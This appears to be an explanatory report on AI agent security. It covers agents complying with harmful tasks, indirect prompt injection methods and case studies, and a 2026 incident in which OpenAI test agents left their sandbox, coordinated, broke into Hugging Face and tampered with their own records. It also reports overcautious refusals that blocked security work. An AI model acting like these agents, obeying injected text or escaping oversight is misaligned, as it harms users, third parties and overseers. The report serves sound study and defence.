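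Instructions in the harness can restore some refusals. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added two sentences telling the agent to refuse malicious or illegal requests, GPT-4o's refusals under the template rose from 13.6% to 89.4%, while Mistral Large 2 still refused nothing. GPT-4o could evidently already recognise many of these requests as harmful but had not acted on it. Saha and colleagues told their agents to check both the request and the files in the workspace for possible harm before starting. Compliance fell by 19 to 43 percentage points in four of the five models they tried, and hardly changed in Qwen3-235B. Such instructions only help where the provider controls the harness, because an attacker who runs their own can leave them out.

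### Results for newer models

The gap between chat and agent behavior persisted in models released after 2024. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, wrote instructions in an Excel spreadsheet for making mustard gas while using a graphical interface in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic found kinds of misuse there that were "absent or much rarer in text-only interactions", and concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in such settings. Claude Opus 4.5 had given similar results in the same environment, so the weakness had gone unnoticed in the previous model.

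Later Claude models have improved on some of these tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, although it also refused more of the legitimate ones.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model sold with additional safeguards for general use (Fable) and looser ones for vetted customers (Mythos). When tested as Mythos, the model refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often as other recent Claude models did, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful chat messages somewhat more often. Chat and agent behaviour can evidently change independently, so a developer cannot infer one from the other.

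According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation that it could not verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. This finding matters more for the break-ins of 2025 and 2026, because several of those intruders began with such a claim. Testing only openly criminal requests would miss this weakness.

These results mostly compare one Claude model with another, so they cannot show how much the same model's behavior still differs between matched chat and agent tasks. Comparing companies is harder still. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's system card for that model, Mowshowitz called the card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. The figures for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are too old to be of much use in judging GPT-6 Astra or Google's current models.

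### Why refusals transfer poorly

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Kumar and colleagues favour the view that developers had taught models to refuse mainly in conversations, so a browser task looked unlike the training examples. The paired requests fit this explanation because the models' behaviour changed even though the meaning of the requests hardly did. The RedCode results fit it too, since models that normally refused plain-English requests for malware often accepted them when the prompt looked like unfinished code.

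When Kumar and colleagues gave the models dummy tools, such as one for sending email, but no browser session, the models refused about as well as ordinary chatbots, so having tools was not enough to weaken the refusals. This may be because developers had already included simple tool calls in the training. A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, only one of them with examples of refusing agent tasks. None of the four teams did that, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

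A model can also miss a harmful goal when each step toward it looks harmless. A thousand clicks on an advertisement can be fraud, for example, even though each click is harmless. The espionage group of 2025 exploited this weakness, but the weakness cannot explain much of the gap between chat and agent refusals in BrowserART, because those agents received the whole harmful request at the start.

*Breaking the Code* provides better evidence that hiding the goal matters. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests when it had to write a malicious program in an empty folder, and 97% when the folder held a malicious project of several files and it only had to fill in one missing function. Saha and colleagues think the second task looks like ordinary code completion. Filling in one function is also a smaller job than writing a program, so hiding the goal may not explain the whole difference.

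Agents also read far more text than chatbots, and a long prompt might make a model less likely to refuse. Kumar and colleagues tested this by placing a Wikipedia page of almost 25,000 tokens before each chat request. Only Gemini 1.5 then gave harmful answers more often. Prompt length alone therefore explains little, although a Wikipedia page is a poor substitute for a long record of the model's own actions.

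The most direct evidence comes from cases where a model refuses and then complies. In one log that Saha and colleagues examined, GPT-4.1 declined to write a program for flooding a server with traffic. The harness then sent an automatic message telling it to continue as it thought best and never to ask for a human response. The model planned an "educational" version and began to write the program. Saha and colleagues blame the loop of planning and tool use for weakening the refusal, but the automatic message surely contributed. In a chat, a refusal ends the turn and the user has to think of another approach. Here the harness prompted the model again automatically, so the attacker didn't have to. Some of the gap between chat and tool use therefore comes from the harness, and a developer could fix that part without retraining the model by making the loop stop at a refusal.

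An agent can write a refusal and still carry out the task. Several agents in BrowserART apologised, said they could not help, and kept clicking. One that used o1-preview declined to answer the security question on a stranger's account, then looked for a different question it could answer.

AgentHarm includes something close to a controlled test. It uses a setting, offered by some providers, that lets developers force a model to call a tool when it might otherwise reply in words. This setting cut Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate from 83.7% to 63.3% and raised its harm score from 11.1% to 33.9%. Claude 3 Opus's refusal rate hardly changed, but its harm score rose from 14.4% to 29.5%. A refusal after two or three tool calls may come too late to prevent the harm.

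### Attempted and completed harm

The experiments differ a great deal in how much they check of what happens after an agent complies.

Saha and colleagues followed each request through four stages. With an empty folder, the agents complied with 60.5% of requests on average and produced harmful code for 57.8%. The code was free of syntax errors in 52.3% of cases and ran to the end without failing in 27.2%, so fewer than half of the compliant answers led to a program that ran. When asked to complete a single malicious file, the agents complied more often, at 77.7%, but only 4.3% of the results ran. In about half of those tasks, the agent failed at least once to replace a placeholder in the file. With a whole project to work from, 84.0% complied and 31.3% produced a program that ran.

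Even these figures do not measure harm, because a program that exits without an error may still fail to do what its author wanted, and the researchers restricted the agents' network access. In RedCode, antivirus tools flagged at most 5.6% of any agent's programs as malicious.

The part of RedCode in which agents run risky code comes closest to observing completed actions. Each of its 4,050 test cases runs in a real container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. If the task is to delete a system file, for example, a script then checks whether the file is gone. Guo and colleagues could therefore distinguish requests that the agent rejected from those it tried and failed to carry out, without relying on a model's judgment. The 19 agents they tested rejected few requests and completed many. The agents were more cautious about commands that would plainly damage the operating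 system, and less cautious when requests came in ordinary language instead of code.

Some older models were less dangerous because they were bad at using tools. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 0.8% of AgentHarm's plain requests, but it scored 62.7% on those it didn't refuse, while GPT-4o scored 90.1% on those it didn't refuse. GPT-3.5 Turbo made up details that its tools needed, and called several tools at once when one depended on another's result. Models have become much better at long tasks since then, so a compliance rate that was tolerable in 2024 would probably lead to more harm today.

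### Legitimate security work

A model could score perfectly on all of these tests by refusing everything. That would hurt security professionals, because much of their work looks like an attack.

Some tests don't clearly separate harmful actions from ordinary ones. RedCode's 25 kinds of risky code include deleting system files, but also ordinary bugs, such as failing to handle an unexpected input. Agents seldom refused to run the buggy code, and the benchmark counts each run as a successful attack, even though most programmers would be annoyed by an agent that refused. The high overall attack success rate therefore partly reflects a willingness to run buggy code as well as to do harm.

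*Breaking the Code* has a similar problem with its reworded requests. One asks for a program that simulates many connections to a server, which could be an attack or a test of how much traffic the server can handle. The judge was told in advance that the request was malicious, so an innocent reading could not count in the agent's favour.

Andriushchenko and colleagues included harmless versions of their tasks, and the models almost never refused them. But a model can easily tell ordering a forged passport from its harmless version, reporting a lost passport to a consulate. It is harder to decide whether to refuse a request that an attacker and a defender would word the same way.

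Newer safeguards that err on the side of refusal can also block harmless work. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's September system card says that Fable 5.1 triggers fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 did at launch, and that all users may use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Anthropic still expects its safety classifiers to block some harmless work, and says it chose a wider safety margin because the model had become more capable at cyber tasks.

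A provider can verify the customer instead of guessing intent from the request. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that organisations that do beneficial security work can apply for access to Mythos. However, verification makes a customer's account more valuable to steal.

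## Can a web page or file take control of the agent?

A stranger can put instructions in a web page or file that cause an agent to act against its user, using that user's files, accounts and permissions. This is called indirect prompt injection. Verifying customers doesn't prevent it, because the attacker doesn't have to be a customer. Injections that researchers wrote in advance now rarely work on leading models, but attackers who keep revising their text still often succeed against most of the models tested that way.

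### One stream of text

In the rainfall example, suppose a vandal edited the public table so that one cell contained a request to delete the user's files. An ordinary charting program would reject the cell or print it as a label, because a programmer fixed its commands in advance and the table can't add to them. A language model has no such separation between commands and data, so the vandal's words can influence its next action just as the user's can.

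Developers train models to give instructions from the developer and the user more weight than text from a web page. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. But it is a learned tendency, like refusing to help with a crime, and the right text can overcome it.

A model trained to ignore every instruction in outside material would fail at ordinary tasks, such as following an installation guide or the notes programmers leave for coding agents in their files. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) studied hidden text aimed at AI on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and report faults. Stripping out invisible comments would have stopped the attacks it found, but would also have removed every legitimate hidden instruction. The agent therefore has to judge which instructions serve its user, and an attacker can imitate those.

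*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) treats injections and jailbreaks as fundamentally different problems, even though some techniques work for both, because in an injection the attacker is not the user. The attacker needs no account with the provider, so the provider can't ban them. The request may also be acceptable if someone else made it. For example, an agent should delete emails when the mailbox's owner asks, so teaching it to refuse harmful requests won't help if it mistakes the attacker's words for the owner's. Anyone who can add text to something the agent reads can attempt an injection, including another agent.

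### From a wrong answer to a stranger's program

If a chatbot can only browse, an injection mostly affects what it tells the user. Kurakin and colleagues mention researchers who hid instructions in their papers so that an AI reviewer would praise them. An injection might also get the model to leak part of a conversation by including it in a web address it requests.

If the agent has a shell, an attacker can use the same trick to delete files, gain higher privileges or install a backdoor, according to *SkillShield* (2026). This can amount to remote code execution, where a stranger runs programs on the user's machine. Attackers usually need a software flaw to do that, but a coding agent runs programs by design, so they only need to give it a plausible reason to run the ones they choose.

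OpenAI warns Codex users with an example that goes roughly like this:

1. A programmer asks the agent to fix a fault that a stranger has reported on the project's public page.
2. The agent fetches the report, which describes the fault and asks the reader to run a short command that reproduces it.
3. The agent runs the command, which also sends a record of the latest change to the code to a server that the stranger controls.
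4. The output enters the prompt, and the agent carries on with the repair.

Reproducing a fault is usually the first step in fixing it, so a competent programmer might do what the agent did. The person using the agent may see only a closing message about the repair. OpenAI's example leaks very little, but a similar command could send out a file of passwords or install a program that stays on the machine.

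An injection can also keep working after the agent has moved on to another task. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, examined the sandbox in which ChatGPT ran code for data analysis. A prompt could make the model start a background program that watched for uploaded documents and replaced their links with malicious ones. The service wiped the sandbox when a session ended, but a session could last several hours, and people often email such documents to colleagues or post them on a shared site.

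The background program didn't need to leave the sandbox, because the user uploaded documents to it and downloaded them again. This kind of isolation protects the provider's computers better than it protects the user's work. Park also found, in June 2024, that a spreadsheet containing a certain kind of link caused an error that the service did not handle properly. OpenAI patched the problem in December 2024. The study shows what a successful injection could do, but does not estimate how often a model would follow one.

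### What removing each part of the trifecta prevents

The Codex example meets all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta because the code is private, the fault report is untrusted, and the command can send data out. Willison describes a demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool, that also meets them. The security company PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type in an online guide. Google's Gemini model read the guide, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser to send them to a malicious site.

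Willison was writing about the theft of data. Taking away one of the three conditions stops that, but an injection may still do other damage:

| Condition removed | What this prevents | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private data | The attacker finds nothing worth stealing | Attack other people's systems, or slip a flaw into code that the agent writes |
| Exposure to untrusted content | The attacker's text never reaches the model | Nothing, provided that no stranger can write to anything the agent reads |
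| A way to send data out | The attacker cannot collect what the agent finds | Delete or corrupt files, or mislead the user |

Removing untrusted content would be the most complete solution, but it would also rule out searching the web and installing most software. Untrusted content is difficult to remove even for an agent that works only within its owner's project, since strangers can post bug reports there. A coding agent without access to private data can't do much for a company whose code is private.

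Developers usually try to restrict communication instead, which can leave gaps. Willison, in *Codex agent internet access*, pointed out that OpenAI's preset allowlist contained 71 domains for downloading software components. Any of them might offer a way to send data out.

### The penetration tests of 2025

Of the two products the IBM team attacked, the better documented was an agent that repaired code on GitHub. When a project's owner tagged a bug report, the agent read the report and the code, then proposed a fix. The attacker in the test was a stranger who could post reports but not change the code.

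Eykholt and colleagues found that this stranger could compromise both the project and the machine that ran the agent. When a report contradicted the code, the agent often relied on the report, so a forged error message could make it recommend a harmful repair. The stranger could also make it run system commands. The team used these commands to connect the agent's machine to an outside one, and through that connection they reached stored copies of other projects that used the agent.

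The developers had relied on three protections, and each failed for its own reason:

- **The owner's approval.** The developers regarded an owner who tagged a report as "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". But the stranger could format the instructions so that they were invisible on the page, while the agent read the raw text. The owner approved something that looked harmless.
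- **The list of permitted commands.** The developers had built it from commands that the agent often used in benchmark tests. Some of them had little-known features for launching other programs, so permission to run one was in effect permission to run anything.
- **The monitoring of the company's servers.** It watched for suspicious activity from outside addresses. The agent's actions came from a trusted internal service, so it raised no alarm.

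The assistant also posted detailed feedback when an injection failed, so an attacker could refine the injection on their own project before using it on a more valuable one.

The second product was a platform on which customers built their own agents. The attacker was a customer, so the test did not involve injection, but it showed what an injected agent might have reached. The sandbox held security certificates and data from earlier sessions, and it could contact any machine on the internet. The platform's developers had assumed that customers would add their own protections before deploying an agent.

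Two products from 2025 can't show how common such weaknesses are. The GitHub assistant also used open models that its developers ran themselves. A current model might have ignored the instructions, but it would still have been the only effective barrier between a stranger's report and everybody's code.

In February 2026, Eykholt and colleagues analysed a newer design, OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that connects to messaging apps. It had many more protections, including sandboxes for some tools, but its main session still ran outside a sandbox by default, with the user's own permissions. In theory, an injection could make the agent rewrite its own settings or code and turn the protections off.

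### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

Early experiments used fixed attacks, which researchers write in advance and place where the agent will read them. By mid-2025 these no longer worked on leading models, according to Kurakin and colleagues. But real attackers can see what failed and try something else. In late 2025, researchers let a language model rewrite the attacks in this way, and the success rate against twelve published defences rose from nearly zero to over 90%.

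*BrowseSafe++* (2026) repeated the comparison on newer models. It tested seven browser agents on 1,024 tasks in which a page contained an injection. In their original wording, the injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of the tasks. When they could be revised, with up to 64 attempts per task including the original, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5, and 78.81% to 95.41% against the other five agents.

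Many of those successful attacks only changed the agent's answer. Attacks that had to change something in an application succeeded much less often, in 7.90% of cases against Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. These rates are more relevant to an agent with a shell, because it can do more damage through its actions than through its answers. They are still high, and the rate against Gemini 3.1 Pro was 83.51%.

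Repeated attempts also make an attack more likely to succeed, as they do with jailbreaks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a firm that tests AI systems for weaknesses. VentureBeat gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The table shows how often at least one attempt succeeded.

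| Model and setting | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10, 63% in 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, safeguards on | not given | 57.1% in 200 |

The zero for coding depended on the test, so it offers only limited reassurance about agents with a shell. A later model, Claude Opus 4.8, also faced an adaptive attacker in a coding environment. VentureBeat reports that 7.03% of single attempts succeeded, or 2.09% with safeguards. Opus 4.8 may not be more vulnerable than the earlier model, since a stronger attacker could produce the same difference.

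Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test Claude Code in a mode that replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic check. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then built his own attack, which worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries.

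Rehberger designed his website so that the agent's reasonable efforts to read it ended with the attacker's code running on the machine. The attack didn't rely on instructions, so a model that had learned to disregard every instruction from a stranger could still have run the code. The sample is too small for the percentage to be reliable, but one success shows that the earlier result of zero did not cover this kind of attack.

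### The attacks that people actually use

Experiments in which attackers keep trying may overstate the current danger. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* replayed 43 real attacks from GitHub on five models with simulated tools. Four never followed the injected instructions, while the fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed them in 8 of the 43 attacks (19%). Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five, and companies tend to choose such models to sort every new bug report, a task that exposes the model to text from strangers.

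The study tried each attack once on each model, so it can't show whether repeating an attack would change the result. Some of the resistance also left the user without an answer. Claude Opus returned nothing in 22 of the 43 runs, and Claude Sonnet in 16. An agent that stops working when it meets an injection is safer than one that obeys it, but a stranger can still use an injection to interrupt the user's work.

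Gray Swan tested 13 leading models against human attackers in a three-week contest with $40,000 in prizes. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts across 41 scenarios, including some with coding agents. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates would presumably have been higher if the agent hadn't also had to hide the action.

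### How far better training helps

The newest models resist attacks of this kind much better. Based on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's contests in early 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) estimates that an attacker given 15 attempts would succeed at least once in 8.5% of cases against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that the success rate after 15 attempts also fell for Anthropic's models, from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, though zero successes in a random sample of that size would still be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

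OpenAI credits much of Astra's progress to an automated attacker introduced in *GPT-Red* (2026). The company trains one model to write injections and another to resist them while still finishing the legitimate task. Injections that succeed become training material. On OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making failures about 18 times rarer.

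Those tests also used GPT-Red attacks, so Astra had trained on similar ones. If each of Gray Swan's attacks had the same 0.21% chance of success, independent of the others, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time, but the reported figure is 8.5%. The two tests differ in too many ways for a precise comparison, but a model probably resists the attacks it trained on better than those that other people invent.

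Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind doubt that good benchmark scores mean the problem is solved. Recent Gemini models failed less than 1% of the time on attacks from Gray Swan's contest, so the researchers built a stronger attacker to see whether that rate would stay low. The attacker is a swarm of AI agents that try out injections, compare scores and leave notes for one another. In each of 100 artificial scenarios, the swarm tried to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, the user was booking a tutoring session and the injection had to make the model record health measurements.

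The injected goals were deliberately harmless, because a model may reject an injected order to steal a password just because it recognises theft, and still be unable to tell whose orders it should follow. Harmless actions can also add up to a crime. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together they can make up a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

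The strongest swarms could reliably inject instructions into even models that had looked robust, and the open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash resisted poorly. Every target did worse as the model behind the swarm became more capable. This suggests that progress in AI will help attackers as well as defenders, so a model that is safe at its release may not stay safe. The results measure a weakness in the models, and real thefts would be harder, because Google had switched off the protections that normally surround Gemini, and a model that would log a stranger's health measurements might still refuse to send out a password.

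*INFUSE* (2026) found that 19.6% of attacks succeeded on average across a range of models without added defences, though some of those models were old. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

### Why 0.2% can still be too high

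Most web pages contain no injection, so an agent's risk depends on how many injections it encounters as well as how often they work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one page in 10,000 contains an injection and an agent reads 5,000 pages a day. The agent would encounter an injection about every other day. If each had a 0.21% chance of working, which is Astra's failure rate on OpenAI's tests, one would succeed about every two and a half years.

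Many individual users would accept that. A company with 1,000 such agents would expect about one successful injection a day, compared with about 19 at the earlier failure rate of 3.77%. The training made a great difference, but one a day is still unacceptable if each success lets a stranger run programs on the company's machines.

An attacker who gets an injection onto a popular page doesn't have to choose a victim or pay for each attempt. If 100,000 agents read the page, even a 0.21% chance of success per agent gives about 210 successes.

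Real injections are often cruder than those from an attacker that OpenAI trained to produce them, so the true numbers could be much lower. They could also be very uneven over time. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks succeeded against all seven agents on 27.73% of the tasks, although the attacker had worked on each agent separately. If models share weaknesses, a company could go months without an incident and then have the same page take control of many of its agents. Some successful attacks would do no harm because the agent has no access to anything important or a safeguard blocks the action.

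### The Binance theft

A model that never obeys text from strangers would still obey its user, and an attacker who controls the user's computer can pose as the user. In October 2026, such an intruder used an AI tool in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

The attackers prepared for five months. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in June, an engineer who wanted to install an AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered program. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the company's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malicious software.

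*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the rest of the attack, based on the company's incident report. On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorises payments, and began emptying wallets within minutes. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

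Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post that the only new element was the use of the victim's own AI. He listed the other steps as a poisoned download, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and overly broad permissions, and said "None of it required a model". He seems to be right about those steps, which criminals used long before agents existed.

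How much the AI tool contributed is less clear. The attackers already had access to an engineer's computer and might have reached the other two without it. Constantin's account describes no prompt injection, so the theft is poor evidence of how easily a web page can take over an agent. It is better evidence that companies should limit an internal agent's permissions as carefully as an employee's, since an intruder who takes over an employee's computer may be able to use both sets of permissions.

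## What happened when OpenAI's test agents reached the internet in July 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while trying to pass a test. In the thefts and break-ins described so far, a person always wanted the crime to happen, but nobody had asked these agents to break in. No user had jailbroken them, and no stranger had planted instructions for them to find.

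OpenAI and METR each published a long account of the incident on 26 August. OpenAI's is a technical report, and METR's is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### A test with no direct internet access

The test was ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to break into a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Under the instructions, agents had to use one particular flaw, and any other route would count as a failure.

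OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox, with a shell, Python and a way to install software packages. The sandboxes had no direct connection to the internet. Packages came from Artifactory, a commercial package store that OpenAI hosted on its own machines and that could download new packages from the internet. Many sandboxes used the same store with the same credential, so agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other and from the internet shared access to a machine with an internet connection.

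OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers for cyber requests because this was a capability evaluation. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, and without the second model that reviews risky tool calls. OpenAI's monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, did not cover these evaluations.

In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production harness and instructions could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The incident is therefore better evidence of what the models can do without most of these safeguards than of how often a customer's agent would compromise infrastructure.

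METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack used an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. In an update to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that the research model was a prototype it had never intended to release.

### Warnings in May and June

Agents had been looking for ways to reach the internet since the spring. On 8 May, during training, one agent received a spreadsheet task that required files from Google Drive, which it could not get without internet access. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried to make the package store fetch the files, but the attempt failed and left a stray file in the store.

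Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file deliberately left a note in the store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the store, partly by using what they had read on the board.

On the same day, agents in a separate project that did have limited web access found six Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally made public, and used them to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but its agents were already using strangers' Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before it.

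Around the end of May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and found instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's account mentions no action in response.

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym found a new flaw in the package store and gave themselves administrator rights. The next day, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning OpenAI's research network. Staff traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

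This was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in, since the investigators had identified both things the July attack would depend on. The decision may have looked more reasonable at the time, because ExploitGym agents are supposed to attack software, and a network scan by one of them could look like the test working more or less as intended. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

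### The outage and the restart

The agents kept their administrator rights for another week and used them to install their own programs in the package store. Late on 4 July, their heavy use crashed the store. On 5 July, responders found an administrator account and programs that no employee had put there. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and started a fresh copy. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, the store's developer. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

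The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know the board existed or understand why it mattered, although the staff who handled the June alert had already identified it. The leaders treated the crash as a security flaw in a program, fixed the flaw, and restarted the agents that had found it.

OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first message board and the unintended internet access existed, so wiping the store could not remove whatever the model had learned from them. The first of the runs that METR examined began at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July. Three hours later, agents were on the internet again, using a different route through the same store.

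### The second message board

Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for help on what became the main message board. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. According to METR, about 1,200 of them communicated on the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

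This doesn't prove that the board led obedient agents to join an attack. The agents that found it usually had impossible tasks and were already looking for a way to cheat, so they may have been more likely to join one anyway. But the board did let them build on other agents' discoveries, and METR believes that the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached alone.

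The agents divided up the work, with some searching for credentials, others looking for flaws, and a few spending much of their time assigning tasks. The agents developed rules for pausing or vetoing risky steps, and many obeyed them, but the system broke down fairly often. One agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. Another allowed about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead with a risky plan.

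Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this seldom stopped them. One noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it recognised that it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. This is much like an indirect prompt injection, except that the text came from another of OpenAI's agents rather than an attacker.

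A few agents refused to take part, and some took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. One agent, working from a hacked machine, proposed politely emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating a person). METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did. Some agents also tampered with records of their own actions.

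### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 9 July, before they attacked Hugging Face, the agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Modal's chief technology officer says that the customer had left open an entry point that let anyone on the internet run code, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. The agents later launched attacks from this machine. They also found a leaked credential for an account on another service, which OpenAI does not name, and used the account to store files and stolen credentials.

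The agents became interested in Hugging Face because of a restricted dataset containing another model's attempts at CyberGym, a test similar to ExploitGym. One agent thought these attempts might be useful. On the morning of 10 July, an agent found credentials that let it write to the site as other users. Some agents still spent the rest of that day asking for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, while others ran into bot checks or got no reply. The next morning, an agent found a flaw that let many of them download private datasets without asking.

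The table gives the main stages of the attack, with times in UTC.

| Time | Stage |
|---|---|
| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them on the board |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A malicious dataset makes a Hugging Face server reveal internal data, including credentials |
| 11 July, 16:07 | An agent runs its first command on a production server |
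| 11 July, around midnight | An agent that already has full control of one underlying machine gains administrator-level access to a cluster of machines |
| 12 July, early morning | Agents start programs of their own in two connected clusters |
| 12 July, 17:28 | A private CyberGym file of 731 megabytes reaches OpenAI's research environment |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Agents download private source code over Hugging Face's internal network |

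The agents went from running code on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours. By the end, they had run code on 41 production servers, copied four private code repositories, and collected credentials for the company's internal network, databases, cloud accounts and messaging system. One agent changed code in a private repository and proposed the change for adoption, but the change never reached the live service. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models or datasets.

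OpenAI's agents went through stages similar to those of a human intrusion, but they also found and combined previously unknown flaws in the package store and Hugging Face's software. By contrast, the attacks by criminals and spies that Anthropic surveyed in 2026 used no techniques that were new to defenders. The agents also relied on ordinary carelessness, since the first credentials were publicly accessible.

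The attack had begun to weaken before Hugging Face shut it down. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, and it is unclear how much further the full group would have got.

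### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several weak signals together pointed to a break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an autonomous system that had carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had reported the intrusion to the police and did not know whose system it was. It suggested that the attacker had either jailbroken a hosted model or used an unrestricted open-weight one.

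To work out what had happened, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack with their own cyber safeguards off. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Willison considered this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

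The day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected any of OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's agents were still running, and some were now targeting the company's own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of the package store's credentials. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a research cluster. Agents using a different internal model had got back into the package store with a key that earlier agents had left behind. Early on 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used as message boards and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

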